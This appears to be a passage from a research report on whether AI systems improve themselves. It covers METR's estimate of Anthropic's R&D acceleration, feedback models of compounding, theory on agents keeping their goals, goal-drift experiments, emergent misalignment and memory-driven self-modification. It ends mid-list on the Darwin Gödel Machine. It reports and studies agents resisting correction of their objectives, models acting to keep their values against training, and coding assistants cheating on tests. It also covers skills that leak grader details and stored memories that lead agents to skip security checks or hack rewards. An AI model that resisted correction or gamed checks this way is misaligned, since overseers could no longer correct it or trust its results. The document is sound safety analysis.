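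Results from other tests of the same skill are less impressive. In *EvoMaster* (2026), an agent post-trained a four-billion-parameter Gemma model for GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each. The first version copied an instruction from the prompt instead of answering. The agent noticed this and fixed it by changing the training format, but the final version scored 30.13%, with a standard error of 2.17 points, only a little above the 25% expected from random guessing.

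The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, tests whether AI can improve code that people have already optimised. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimated that people needed about 16 hours for each further 1% speed-up, though it called the figure very uncertain. Most of that time went on ideas that failed. METR then had six AI models start from a highly optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000, and agents have so far made only small contributions. Improving heavily optimised code is probably closer to a leading AI company's daily work than tuning code that nobody has optimised yet.

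### What Anthropic's figures count

Much of the evidence about successors at leading companies comes from the companies themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May. The figure doesn't measure who decided what the code should do or whether an experiment was worth running. Chen and colleagues cite the figure but say they use Anthropic's essay as a framing device, not as evidence.

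In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. This sounds closer to self-improvement, though in Anthropic's scheme humans still supervise the work Claude leads. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, so the evaluation was not independent. The figure describes how people and AI divide the work, and research could speed up a lot or hardly at all as Claude's share grows.

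Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from this that coding agents alone more than double an Anthropic researcher's effective output, if a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with him.

A simple economic model shows how to infer research output from the amount of code produced. Suppose coding used to take a share s of a researcher's time, and extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. In the standard version of this model, an eightfold rise in code multiplies research output by 8 to the power s. Output rises to about 2.8 times its earlier level if coding took half the researcher's time, and doubles if it took a third.

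Readers of Kwa's note suggested that every research result may need a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding used to take half the time, even instant code could only double research output, and research would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code would then include a lot that research didn't need. One reader also argued that a company might test many more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

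METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of people who use AI tools. Measured speed may overstate the gain in value, because people may use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that were never worth prioritising. AI could also make more valuable work possible, which a measure of speed can miss. Such surveys are also weak evidence because people are poor judges of their own productivity.

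That weakness matters because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the research and development section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and argued that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a substantial acceleration before AI took over research completely. By October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated those replies as very weak evidence.

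### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR then spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 staff members. The blogger thezvi quotes its report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is an index of many benchmark scores, which has risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval excludes 1, which is good evidence that progress on these benchmarks sped up, but it doesn't establish a doubling because it includes values well below 2. METR allowed a wider range for its overall estimate and would not have been surprised by a true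 figure of 1.3 or 3.

These numbers seem to conflict with Anthropic's August risk report. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in that report that it did not believe its models were yet producing two years of progress in one.

| Estimate | Speed-up of progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | less than two years of progress in one |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | at least 1.5 times |
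| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 times |
| METR's index estimate, November 2026 | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |

The estimates are more compatible than they look. The Opus figure reported by thezvi is a lower bound, so the actual speed could be higher. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku figure because METR included newer, unreleased models. Three of those models finished training between July and October, so part of METR's evidence did not exist when Anthropic wrote its August report. The system card's finding of no sustained doubling and the later estimate of 1.9 could therefore both be right.

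But METR also read a private version of the August report, along with other internal data, and said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Newer models can't explain that criticism, because it concerns how Anthropic described the situation in August.

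As thezvi points out, a reader who sees only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. A real acceleration would make the progress curve steeper rather than just shift it up. The unreleased models fit the steeper curve better, but few people outside Anthropic can examine them.

METR's measure could mislead in two other ways. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not extend to messier work. Infobae adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Members of METR's team disagreed about some of this.

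The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute (the processing power used to train a model) and guessed that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that guess is right and the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, the pace would still have risen to about 1.2.

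Other developments can steepen the same curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration across the industry on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models. A better training method can speed up progress even if AI does nothing to develop the next model. METR thinks causes other than AI's help with research probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

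AI mostly helped as an assistant. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people. METR's assessment therefore supports the claim that AI helped produce successors, but it doesn't show that AI produced one alone.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he agreed that AI was speeding up research, said it was "hard to say exactly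 how much", and promised a company analysis within weeks. METR had seen the evidence and did not depend on Anthropic's conclusions, so its estimate deserves more weight than a company survey, but less than a result that others can reproduce.

### When gains compound

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes beyond a doubled pace. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes the version that Tom Davidson studies at the nonprofit Forethought Research. A company with AI as good as a top human researcher could run thousands or millions of copies, and each generation could design the next. Based on interviews with AI researchers, estimates of the possible jump in pace range from twofold to twentyfold.

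Whether such a process levels off depends on how much each gain contributes to the next. The following calculation is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose some improvement speeds up research by one unit, and the better models that result add another g units. Those g units then add g × g, and so on:

total = 1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g), for g below 1

At g = 0.5, the total approaches 2 units, so the feedback doubles the original gain. At g = 0.8, the total approaches 5 units. At g = 1, every round adds as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the last.

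| g | Total after 3 rounds of feedback | After 10 rounds | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 11.0 | none |
| 1.1 | 4.6 | 18.5 | none |

After three rounds, g = 1.0 and g = 1.1 give similar results. Small errors in g also matter a lot near 1, since the limit doubles from 5 at g = 0.8 to 10 at g = 0.9. The formula doesn't include time, so ten rounds could take ten months or thirty years.

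A real loop can therefore still die out. "AI helps to build better AI" is true for any g above zero, but an explosion needs g to reach about 1 and stay there. It may well fall instead, because researchers usually find the easiest improvements first. If g fell from 0.8 to 0.6, 0.4 and then 0.2, the total after four rounds would be about 2.5, half the total that a constant 0.8 would eventually give.

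METR's estimate isn't enough to determine g. Suppose the pace of research has risen from 1 to 1.9. Better tools could have added the whole 0.9 directly, with no feedback, or they could have added 0.45, which feedback at g = 0.5 then doubled to 0.9. To tell these two cases apart, an investigator would have to know how much of this year's speed-up came from models that last year's speed-up had produced.

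In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement, which is listed in METR's research notes (*Notas de investigación*). The paper models how AI may speed up AI research, and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. A single estimate of the current pace can't settle that second question.

### What could hold the loop back

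However many researchers there are, human or artificial, they have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. Shi and colleagues estimate very roughly that one trial on their 30-billion-parameter model takes about a thousand times as much compute as one on a small model of the kind used in earlier automated research. An agent can repeat an experiment on a small model until the random variation averages out, but each repeat on a large model is another full training run. Extra copies of the agent don't help much if they are all waiting for the same machines.

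Another argument for expecting a slowdown is based on how companies divide their compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, attributed part of the recent speed of progress to reinforcement learning, which had started from a small share of total compute. A company can easily increase a small share tenfold, but once the share is large, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total. The forecast therefore predicted slower progress in 2026 or 2027. METR's November assessment found no slowdown at Anthropic by October, although it used a different measure.

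METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data and compute, and found no convincing evidence that any would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Even if no bottleneck appears for a year, g could still be 0.3 or 0.9, because progress can continue without compounding strongly.

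The remaining constraint is the evaluator. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules. AI research has better evaluators now, but many of them test what is easy to grade. If agents get much better at passing those tests and only slightly better at choosing what to study, g could be high for a while and then drop.

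None of these limits proves that g must stay below 1, because a more capable model might design cheaper experiments, find better evaluators or get more out of the same compute. Someone who argues for a limit should say roughly how soon it would take effect, while the case for an explosion needs a reason why g won't fall.

### The evidence a weight-level claim needs

The first step is to identify the two versions. A developer can check whether the weights file changed by comparing digital fingerprints of it recorded before and after the supposed improvement. For a successor, the developer should name both models and describe what the earlier one did, such as writing training data, scoring answers, running experiments, or choosing among finished versions, because a claim like "our AI helped" is too vague to test.

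The next step is to test both versions with the same scaffold, tools and computing budget. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) shows how much a score can change while the weights stay the same. In one series, edits to the scaffold around a small Qwen model raised its score from 0.156 to 0.225 in three rounds. Later, the score of an unchanged scaffold fell from 0.305 to 0.269 when the experimenters allowed the model a longer context. If an announcement compares an old model in an old scaffold with a new model in a new one, readers can't tell which change produced the gain.

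The test questions should be ones that the loop has never used for training or selection. In A-Evolve-Training, the score on the internal test rose nine points in round 3, but the gain outside that test was one point. Testing skills that nobody was trying to improve also helps, because new weights affect every task and a gain on one may hide a loss on another. The loss might be forgotten knowledge or a change in what the model tends to pursue.

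Even when a new model is better, showing that AI caused the improvement requires a comparison in which the AI's contribution is missing or comes from elsewhere. SEAL's experiment did this well by comparing the model's own notes with the raw text and with notes from another model. A company could give similar projects to teams with and without its newest model and compare the results after several months. This would be expensive, and a company in a race may not want to slow half its teams down. The share of merged code written by AI is much easier to report, but it can't replace the comparison.

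A test for compounding has to use the improved model to do the next round of improving. Researchers could give a model a fixed budget to train a successor, give the successor the same budget and task, and repeat this for several generations, while people keep control of the tests. If each gain is half the previous one (g = 0.5), a first gain of six points would be followed by gains of about three and then one and a half. If the gains stay the same size (g = 1), the second and third would also be about six. Random variation between training runs could easily hide a difference of one or two points, so each generation would need several runs.

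## Checking whether the objective changed

Changing a model's weights can make it more capable and also change what it pursues, and a higher test score doesn't show whether its goals have changed. Omohundro (2008) made the best-known argument about AI and goals in *The basic AI drives*. He predicted that an advanced agent would improve almost everything about itself except its goal, and argued that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent acts to make that number as high as it can on average.

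### Why an agent would keep its goal

An agent deciding whether to change its goal needs a standard for the decision, and its present goal is the only one it has. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of an agent that loves books and somehow acquires the goal of burning them. Judged by its love of books, a future spent burning them is terrible, so the agent will avoid the change if it foresees it. The same reasoning applies to changes that people try to make. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a chess-playing robot resists an attempt to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

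A faster search algorithm would help the robot win more games, so it has good reason to accept one. If Omohundro is right, self-improvement doesn't imply goal change, because the goal that gives the agent a reason to improve also gives it a reason to keep that goal.

Omohundro allowed for a few exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, or take up so much storage that the agent would gain by deleting parts it never expects to use. An agent might also add a preference for revenge to its utility function to deter attackers. An agent that would otherwise be destroyed might accept a partial change to its goal, because keeping some of it is better than keeping none.

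The argument assumes that the agent foresees what a change will do and judges the result by its present goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes mathematically what happens when an agent fails to do one or the other.

### Three ways to value the future

In their model, an agent acts in steps, and after each action it observes the result. Its policy is the rule that picks the next action from the whole history so far. Its utility function gives the history a score between 0 and 1 at every step. A discount factor γ (gamma), also between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less:

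total value = score₁ + γ × score₂ + γ² × score₃ + …

An action ordinarily affects only the outside world, but Everitt and colleagues add a second part that determines what the agent will be like at the next step. In **policy modification**, the agent chooses a new policy. In **utility modification**, it chooses a new utility function and then takes actions that score well under that function. Everitt and colleagues assume the agent can make any such change at any time, because an agent that doesn't modify itself with this much freedom won't do so with less.

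Changing tactics doesn't count as modifying the policy. A chess agent that switches openings after three defeats is still following the same policy, because that policy already determined how it would respond to those defeats.

The main example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It gets a reward for winning, and its utility is simply the latest reward. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1, after which every situation gets a perfect score. Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it values its future:

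- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step.
- An **ignorant** agent scores the future with its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will choose all its actions.
- A **realistic** agent also uses its present utility function, but works out which policy it will actually have after the change.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how differently these agents behave. Let γ = 0.9, so a score of x at every step has a total value of x / (1 − 0.9) = 10x. Suppose an agent that keeps its utility function plays well and averages 0.6 per step. An agent that rewrites the function no longer has any reason to prefer a good move to a bad one, so suppose its average falls to 0.1 by the old function. The values below start from the step after the decision.

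| Agent | Value it sees in keeping | Value it sees in rewriting | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 1 × 10 = 10 | rewrites |
| Ignorant | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | either |
| Realistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | keeps |

The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well whatever it does, so it can't predict that a rewrite would leave it with one unit instead of six.

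Everitt and colleagues prove that these outcomes extend beyond chess. For a hedonistic agent, always choosing the constant 1 is an optimal policy, because it reaches the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), from any starting point. For an ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in a self-modification have the same value, so an optimal ignorant agent may or may not modify itself, and could ruin its own play by accident.

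The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function. Every policy it later adopts will then choose actions that are just as good by that function. Suppose the agent were about to adopt a policy that would act worse after some observation. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so adopting this policy would lower its expected value now, and an optimal agent wouldn't do that. The same reasoning applies to each later policy.

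This result is narrower than "intelligent agents never change their goals". It covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a later policy could be terrible in situations that never arise. It allows harmless rewrites, such as faster code that makes the same moves. It also doesn't rule out an agent that tampers with the chess program to get rewards for games it lost. A realistic agent keeps a badly written utility function as firmly as a good one, so it will resist designers who try to correct it.

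### When a goal-keeping agent changes anyway

Real agents make mistakes, and Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked whether small ones matter. They consider an agent that may fall short of the best possible total value by up to ε (epsilon), as judged at the start. A loss at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) of its size when judged from the start, so a small allowance now permits a much larger loss later:

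largest expected loss at step t = the smaller of ε / γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent can lose up to 0.1 at step 1, about 0.29 at step 11 and about 1.0 at step 23. By step 45, the limit on this loss reaches 10, the most any agent could achieve. For an agent that can't modify itself, the limit stays at 0.1.

Other flaws don't compound like this. Tětek and colleagues examined agents with a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or too strong a preference for the near future. Each agent still picks the best actions by its own standard, so it has no reason to adopt a policy that standard rates as worse. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step loses at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 in utility, however long it runs.

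All these figures are worst cases, and the model includes no people who could correct the agent. Typical imperfect agents may decline far more slowly, or not at all. But since every real agent is an imperfect optimiser, the theorem about realistic agents can't guarantee that a real one will keep pursuing its original goal.

Even a perfect optimiser might change its goal if others would treat it better as a result. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020), an AI promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Alice doesn't believe the promise, because once she has been nice, the AI has nothing to gain by giving the reward. To add some numbers, suppose her kindness raises the AI's utility by 10 and giving the reward lowers it by 3. If the AI keeps its original goal, Alice won't be nice and the AI ends up with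 0. If it visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise lowers its utility by 5, it will keep its promise, Alice will be nice, and the AI will end up with 10 − 3 = 7 by its original function.

The AI judged the change by its present goal, as Omohundro expected, and accepted it. The case is also consistent with the theorem, because Everitt and colleagues assume that the world's responses don't depend on how the agent modifies itself, and Alice's response does depend on it. Miller and colleagues add that an AI has this kind of reason to change only if others can observe at least part of its utility function and it cares how they treat it. An AI much more powerful than everyone else would not have this reason.

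### What "objective" means in a trained network

All these results treat the utility function as a separate part that the agent can find and edit. A language model has no such part, so the chess agent's command has no direct equivalent. The model's objective may be its written instruction, its training reward or its learned disposition, and each must be checked for changes in a different way.

| Sense of "objective" | What can change it | How to check |
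|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | a person, another program, or an agent that edits its own prompts or memory | compare the text |
| Training reward | a developer, or an agent with access to the training code | compare the code and any model that assigns scores |
| Learned disposition | training or direct editing of the weights | test behaviour in many situations |

In the chess agent, the utility function both scores outcomes and drives behaviour. In a trained model, the reward scores outputs during training, and the resulting disposition drives behaviour afterwards. If an agent edits the reward code, its behaviour stays the same until somebody trains it with the new code. Further training can also change the disposition while the reward and the instruction stay the same.

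Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, similarly distinguish between goals a model gets from its prompt and goals it acquires in training. They recommend further research on trained goals because these carry greater safety risks.

A changed objective counts as goal self-modification only if the system caused the change, for example by rewriting its standing instructions or producing training data that shifts its successor's disposition. If a developer trains a model for one purpose and shifts its other dispositions as a side effect, the model didn't change its own goal. A system that successfully resists others' attempts to change its objective still has the old one. Researchers have found that models sometimes act to keep their values when training would alter them. This fits Omohundro's prediction but isn't evidence that AI rewrites its own goals.

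### Goal drift in long-running agents

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. Arike and colleagues measured it in a simulated investment fund. They told a model either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies in the fund, and the two goals required buying different shares. They then gave it news articles and emails that encouraged it to pursue the other goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score is the fall in the share of money the model invests correctly. A model that invests 80% of the money correctly without this pressure and 60% with it scores 0.2.

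All four models in the 2025 study drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the prompt stated that the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it asked for lower emissions. Telling the models that this was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly. In a harder version, the models had to pursue profit for a while and then return to their main goal of lower emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing profit for only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell all its old shares after pursuing profit for a long time.

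The models seem to have copied the pattern of earlier behaviour in their context. When Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with meaningless filler of the same length, drift fell sharply in almost every case, so distance from the instruction wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with random text, drift grew with the number of such replies. They call this second result only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

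In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that this sort of pressure caused almost no drift over 30 steps. They then gave each model the transcript of a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted, and let it continue for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini stuck to it consistently.

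Some apparent goal drift was a misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini followed the goal imperfectly until the prompt stated that the model's budget included the shares it already held.

Menon and colleagues also tried the reverse. They had a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its original instructions to ask for lower emissions, without announcing the change in the conversation. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. So a model's written instructions can change while its behaviour still serves the old goal.

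Agents can also fail over long runs without taking up a new goal. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes a goal that has dropped out of the context from one that is still there but that the model no longer applies to the right object. Restoring the instruction fixes the first problem, but the second needs a different repair. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that broke down into loops from which it rarely recovered, and the breakdowns had no clear link to how full the context was.

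The weights stayed fixed in all these drift experiments, and a fresh episode would start without the history that caused the drift. The results are good evidence about reliability over long runs, but they don't show that a model has adopted new values. Inherited drift is still a practical concern, because an agent that passes its transcript to another may pass on the drift too.

### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

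A lasting change in disposition is more likely to come from training. In **emergent misalignment**, fine-tuning a model (training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset) makes it behave badly in areas the data didn't cover. Researchers discovered the effect in 2025 using code with security flaws. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The effect therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws.

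The 2026 paper then looked for the cause in the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Harmful training in four unrelated areas relied on the same small set of activation patterns, which existed before any fine-tuning. Blocking these patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Narrow training may therefore bring out a character the model could already play, instead of building a new goal.

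Other findings support this. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varied across questions and that the model's activations before the narrow training partly predicted it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared separately fine-tuned models and ranked their attention heads (components that move information between parts of a text) by their link to misalignment. Three of the top five heads were in the same locations in every model.

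It is less clear how stable the change is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this effect came from differences in response length. When the lengths were matched, further training could make the models misaligned and then aligned again, repeatedly. A disposition this sensitive to surface features of the data is unlikely to be a settled new objective.

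Misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment scores for identical outputs change substantially with the judge and the pass mark, and that the usual score doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper's benchmark compares each model before and after fine-tuning on eight kinds of bad behaviour, pairs each harmful training set with a harmless one, and reports ability and coherence separately.

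People chose the training data in these experiments, so none of them shows goal self-modification. The danger from self-improvement arises in loops where a model produces its own training data. Suppose the coding assistant finds a way to cheat on its tests, and the training program keeps the cheating solutions because they passed. The next version might learn only that trick, or it might learn to cheat more generally. Learning to cheat more generally would be a change of objective that the assistant had helped to cause.

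### A new objective or a new strategy

A system can behave very differently while pursuing the same goal. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents spent hours building browser games, with around a thousand model calls per game. The benchmark measured separately whether an agent followed its own initial plan and whether its work still served the task. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's score for following its plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, but its score for serving the task stayed at 100%. Most of the unplanned work was additions approved after the agent had written its plan, which a measure of departures from the plan would have counted as drift.

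Some measures do have that problem. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) put a small model through up to 20 improvement cycles on each of 189 tasks and monitored a "Goal Drift Index". The index combines changes in the meaning, statistical distribution, structure and vocabulary of the model's outputs, and gives meaning the most weight. But an answer that goes from wrong to right also changes in meaning, so the index can rise when a system serves its objective better. The paper also gives two incompatible figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks on which the process settled down.

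There is no standard test yet for whether an agent's objective has changed. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) contrasts an agent that reorders its priorities after new intelligence arrives, which is acceptable, with one that pursues a misreading of its orders, which is drift. Existing methods offer no general criterion for telling these cases apart.

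Behaviour alone can't show whether an agent's objective changed because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, one can always construct a utility function that is maximised by doing exactly what the agent did. A tester who names a goal only after seeing the behaviour will therefore always find one that fits. The tester should instead write down in advance what the old objective and the suspected new one would each lead to, and choose situations in which those predictions differ.

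Suppose the coding assistant gets 100 bugs, each with a shortcut that passes the tests but leaves the software broken. Before an update it took the shortcut 5 times, and afterwards it takes it 60 times. It may have a new objective, but it may also have become worse at repairing software or at noticing that the shortcut fails. The tester can check these possibilities in fresh episodes:

1. Remove the shortcuts. If the assistant repairs as many bugs as it used to, it hasn't lost the skill.
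2. Ask it to review a shortcut that someone else wrote. If it reports that the software is still broken, it understands the problem.
3. State in the instruction that the software must work even if a test fails. If the shortcuts stop, the original instruction was probably unclear.
4. Give it a different kind of task with a crude check, such as a report that must contain certain headings. If it satisfies the check and neglects the report, the change goes beyond software tests.

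If the assistant has the skill, understands the problem and has clear instructions, but still takes shortcuts on several kinds of task, a changed disposition is the best explanation. The tester should also run the same checks on a copy given the same amount of harmless training, because any further training can disturb a model's behaviour.

Asking the system about its goal helps only a little. In the 2025 investment experiments, the goals that models stated at the end of a run closely tracked their drift scores. But Menon and colleagues found that some models identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it, so a correct statement of the goal doesn't rule out drift.

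As with a gain in capability, showing that the assistant caused the change requires a comparison without its contribution. For example, researchers can train a second copy in the same way on similar data written by people. If the objective changes only in the copy trained on the assistant's data, the change is probably goal self-modification. If it changes in both copies, the reward or the training method is the more likely cause.

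## Sorting changes that fit none of the three neatly

Some changes outlast the episode without changing the weights, and others change the weights for only an hour. Neither in-task self-correction nor weight-level self-improvement describes these cases well. The four questions still apply to them: what changed, whether it lasted, who judged it better, and whether the standard changed.

Part of the difficulty is that the formula behaviour = f(c, θ, u) leaves out the scaffold. Write s for the scaffold:

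behaviour = f(c, s, θ, u)

The scaffold supplies part of the context at the start of every episode. If an agent edits a file in the scaffold, the model reads the new version in the next episode, even though its weights haven't changed.

### Memory and skills

Agents can store what they learn in memory files or skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference documents, for one type of work. The agent sees only the skill's name and description until it decides the skill is relevant, then opens the rest.

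*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills help by giving 84 tasks to seven combinations of model and agent software, with fixed programs checking the results. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, to 40.6%. The gain ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare. When the models instead had to write their own procedures before starting, the average pass rate was 1.3 points lower than with no skills at all. Some of these procedures were too vague to use, such as advice to process the data with a certain library without any details of how to do it.

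Those models wrote their procedures before they had tried the tasks. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent try tasks, study its failures and revise the skill, with up to four candidate revisions. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-6 Luna passed 60.7% with the resulting skills and 56.4% with skills written by people. Models can therefore write useful skills if they get feedback.

The agent's procedure for improving skills was itself a skill, which the agent had improved using that same procedure. With the original version of the procedure, the pass rate was 55.9%, 4.8 points lower than with the refined one. Better instructions for improving skills led to better skills, although no weights changed. Gains can therefore feed into further gains in the scaffold alone, so an argument about compounding can't rest on the assumption that compounding needs new weights. But the 4.8 points are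 the total effect of refining the procedure, and don't show whether each refinement makes the next one larger. Tao and colleagues kept the scoring out of the agent's reach, so the standard stayed the same.

A skill can also raise the score by revealing how the grader works. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) compared the instructions, skills and grading code in a later version of SkillsBench. One task required a distance calculated from earthquake data, and the grader accepted only answers within 0.01 km of its own. It rejected the ordinary great-circle distance, 3,553 km, and accepted 3,878 km, which came from a particular map projection that the skill named and the task instructions didn't mention. Skills raised scores by an average of 74.6 points on this and two similar tasks. Leaving out all three lowers the average gain in their data only from 18.7 to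 16.1 points.

Stored experience can also make an agent less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested models with and without a memory of past successes and failures. In the test, some models behaved unsafely with the memory but none did without it, so the fault seems to lie in the stored experience or in how the models used it. The paper reports both weaker safety behaviour and reward hacking during use. Particular incidents in an agent's experience could trigger these problems.

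*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how such a fault can persist. An agent saves interactions that received good feedback and later retrieves those most similar to its current task. Suppose a user thanks the coding assistant for finishing quickly after it skipped a slow security check. The assistant may retrieve that episode whenever another user is in a hurry, and skip the check again.

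Stored files can also turn up where testers don't expect them. SkillsBench's maintainers examined the opening prompts of 190 runs that used the OpenHands agent software. Zhang and Long report that the prompts in 155 of the 184 runs with skills also listed 48 skills built into the software, as did the prompts in four of the six runs that were supposed to have none. A bad instruction in one of those skills could have affected both sides of the comparison. Testers who clear a system's memory should therefore check what the model actually receives.

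### An instruction file that states the purpose

Suppose the coding assistant reads a file at the start of every episode and is allowed to edit it. The first line is "Repair the software so that it works for its users". Adding "Run the tests before finishing" changes the assistant's method, while replacing the first line with "Make all the tests pass" changes its written objective. Neither edit changes the weights, and both last until somebody reverses them.

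The new first line counts as goal self-modification if the assistant later acts on it. This needs testing, because some models in the goal-drift experiments kept pursuing an old goal after researchers rewrote their instructions. A tester can run the same tasks with the old file and the new one. If the assistant neglects broken software only with the new file, the change of objective comes from the file.

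Developers already automate this kind of editing. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GEPA, a method in which a model reads records of an agent's work, proposes new instructions and tests them before keeping any. A new instruction might raise the score because it is clearer, or because it directs the agent towards whatever the score measures. Nobody can tell which from the score alone, so someone has to read the instructions and check the work in another way.

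### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent can also edit the program that runs it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold that had two tools, a command line and a file editor. The system then went through 80 rounds:

1. It picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
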